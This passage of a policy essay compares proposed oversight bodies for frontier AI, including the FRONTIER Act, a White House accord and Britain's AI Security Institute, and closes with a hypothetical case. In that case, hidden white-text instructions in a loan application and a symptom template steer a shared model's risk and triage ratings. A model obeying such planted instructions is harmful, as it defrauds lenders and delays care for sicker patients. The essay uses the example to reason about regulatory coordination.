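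Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread well beyond the largest firms, and admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest investing heavily in protecting infrastructure, and still think the leading companies would need special oversight. That is reasonable, but it means research spending can replace compute only for choosing which companies to watch, not for finding every dangerous model. They also consider laws that combine research spending and compute triggers.

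### The FRONTIER Act's office in the Commerce Department

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, uses both compute and money as criteria. It has three tiers, and companies in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
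| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending in the past three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

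Rep. Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quotes a supporter who says that tying coverage to research spending will spare smaller companies needless red tape. But a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier because it fails the revenue test. The bill would not cover a rich developer at all if it never did a training run above 10^26, since every tier requires one. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, although lower thresholds would be needed to catch dangerous abilities as they become cheaper to develop each year. Anthropic's proposal to start at 10^25 would reduce this problem.

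Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license independent verification organisations. These verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that found a catastrophe was imminent would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, favours the arrangement because it draws on specialists outside government and lets the department concentrate on licensing and emergencies.

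The developer would choose and hire its verifier, which brings back the problem of the rating agencies. As safeguards, the bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding, and one that approved an unsafe developer could lose its licence unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct. The threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent, so a lot depends on whether the office can check the verifiers' work.

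The Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A provisional order would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only with new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

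These orders would be the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. The clause looks like a response to the sudden withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. But it covers only models above 10^26 operations, so officials could still use export controls or other incidental powers on smaller ones. Courts could not review a provisional order on ordinary grounds until a final one followed, so a judge might never consider an order that ended after two or three weeks.

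The bill would fill part of the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed. It counts loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident even if nobody is killed or injured, and it also covers models still in development. But the Secretary probably could not have stopped OpenAI's tests, because the damage was nowhere near catastrophic.

The office may be the weakest part. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post of Under Secretary. An earlier draft gave most of this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year and authority to pay technical experts more. The introduced bill omits the centre, the money and the hiring powers. The new office would still have only 180 days to write its main rules.

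That weakness matters more because the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and apply general laws, such as the nuisance law California is using against OpenAI.

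The blogger Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects that if the Under Secretary does not want to enforce the federal rules, nobody else will be able to, because the states will have permanently lost their powers. This is slightly too strong, since state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers for breaking them. But the bill permits the Under Secretary to write the procedures for opting in and does not require it.

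LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan's new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

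### A voluntary accord and a British institute

President Trump and six companies took a quicker route on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company sets up controls over its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the controls work, hires an outside auditor, and has an independent board committee oversee the results. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking into other systems.

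The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also contains no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) adds that it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply. The White House has since given companies until the end of December to hire their auditors and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, CNA reports. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to check against.

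The accord's advantage is speed, since no statute could have produced six outside auditors in three months. Its promises may also have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission could treat a false claim to follow the accord as deceptive. But a company that openly abandoned the accord would face no penalty under it.

Mondaq reports that OpenAI has proposed replacing Britain's sector-specific approach with rules written for AI and giving the AI Security Institute a central role. The institute already has staff who test frontier models, which most of the American proposals lack. A statute could also give it the power to demand access to those models, though the Business Secretary opposes compulsory testing.

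Replacing the sectoral approach entirely would be a mistake. The institute can judge whether a model helps people hack, but it has no particular knowledge of emergency wards or mortgages. Engineers may also speak less freely to the institute if it can fine their employer. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes putting the institute on a statutory footing and creating a separate oversight body, which would avoid some of this.

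| Body | Legal powers | Technical skill | Independence from industry | Speed | Relation to sector regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New expert agency | Potentially the widest | Must recruit against the developers | Public money, but open to political pressure | Years to set up | Overlaps with some; needs rules for sharing work |
| FINRA-style body | None at first | Could pay competitive salaries | Weak if companies fund the standards | Months for the voluntary stage | Tests models and leaves products to others |
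| FRONTIER Act office | Reports, licences and emergency orders | Relies on outside verifiers | Developers hire the verifiers | 180 days for the main rules; orders take effect at once | They keep their powers over products |
| White House Accord | None | Depends on each auditor | Companies run the checks | Three months to the first auditors | No defined role for them |
| AI Security Institute under a new statute | Whatever Parliament grants | Already has it | Public money, but currently needs companies' goodwill | Testing exists; the statute does not | OpenAI's plan would replace the sectoral approach |

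### What a single body gains and loses

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp considered a similar choice about international organisations in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They used the history of other international regimes to compare one central institution with several scattered ones. A central institution can have more authority, and it is more efficient because participants do not have to repeat the same work. But it may be slow to reach agreement and to adapt, and one bad design or captured leadership can spoil the whole system. They concluded that locking in an inadequate central body could be worse than leaving authority divided.

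The argument about efficiency applies well to national oversight of frontier models. A developer could send one incident report to one office, and giving an unreleased model to one team of testers is safer than giving it to a dozen. The worry about slowness applies less, because an international body often has to wait for many governments to agree, while a national agency can act alone once it has the power.

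In the United States, brittleness may be the greater danger. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would give the main duties to an office without a guaranteed budget and remove the state laws that might make up for the office's failures. Trahan's revision would keep stronger state laws as a backup, though this would duplicate some paperwork. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack suggests that the duplication is worthwhile, at least until a federal office has shown that it can do the work.

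### One flaw, a hospital and a bank

Suppose an American hospital uses the triage tool and an American bank uses the lending system, and both products run on the same version of a general-purpose model. The model is vulnerable to prompt injection, meaning it may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads. A fraudster adds a line in white type to a loan application, telling the model to rate the applicant as low-risk. A website offers a template for describing symptoms, containing a hidden line that tells the model to rank the patient as urgent. When patients copy the template, sicker people wait longer.

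The hospital would probably complain to the software firm. If the tool may have contributed to a death or serious injury, the firm normally has 30 days to report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The bank would treat its losses as fraud and report them to the Treasury, and it must keep that report confidential. Nobody would have much reason to connect the two incidents. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not help, because it defines critical incidents as stolen weights, loss of control, a model that deceives its developer, and catastrophes.

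A body for frontier models could make the connection if it had a confidential list of the model version each regulated product runs on. The FDA and the bank's supervisor would send it any report that might involve the model itself, and the developer would have to report serious flaws that affect many customers. The body would then warn every regulator whose firms use the affected version, privately at first, because a public warning would teach more people the trick.

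The software firm and the bank can limit the damage the same day by stripping hidden text from documents or having a nurse or loan officer check each result. Their regulators can require these steps or order them to stop using the system. Only the developer can repair the model, and neither regulator could easily order it to. Bank supervisors can examine some companies that supply banks, but ordering a developer to retrain a model that thousands of other businesses use would go much further. The new body would need the legal power to set the developer a deadline for the repair.

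Suppose the developer produces a new version that gives little weight to any instruction it finds in a document. The bank's supervisor wants the bank to switch immediately. The triage tool's maker finds that the new version also gives less weight to patients' requests such as "please send an ambulance". This change falls outside the plan the FDA authorised, so the FDA wants the hospital to stay on the old version until it has reviewed the change. But the developer wants to retire the old version, because attackers know how to exploit it.

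No agency currently has the job of settling this. The White House could try to broker an agreement, and the developer could switch off the old version. A better statute would let each sector regulator decide when products in its sector may change versions, and let the frontier body decide whether the old version may stay in service. The second decision affects every sector, so no single sector regulator should make it.

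A regulator could restrict a flawed model without shutting it down. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model for particular people, purposes or means of access, and a body with similar powers over ordinary flaws could close the old version to everyone except hospitals. The body could also require the developer to keep that version running for 60 days while a nurse checks every ranking and the FDA reviews the replacement. If attackers then found a way to use the same flaw to steal patients' records, the body would need the authority to overrule the FDA and shut the old version down. Nurses would then have to rank patients by hand until the FDA cleared the replacement.
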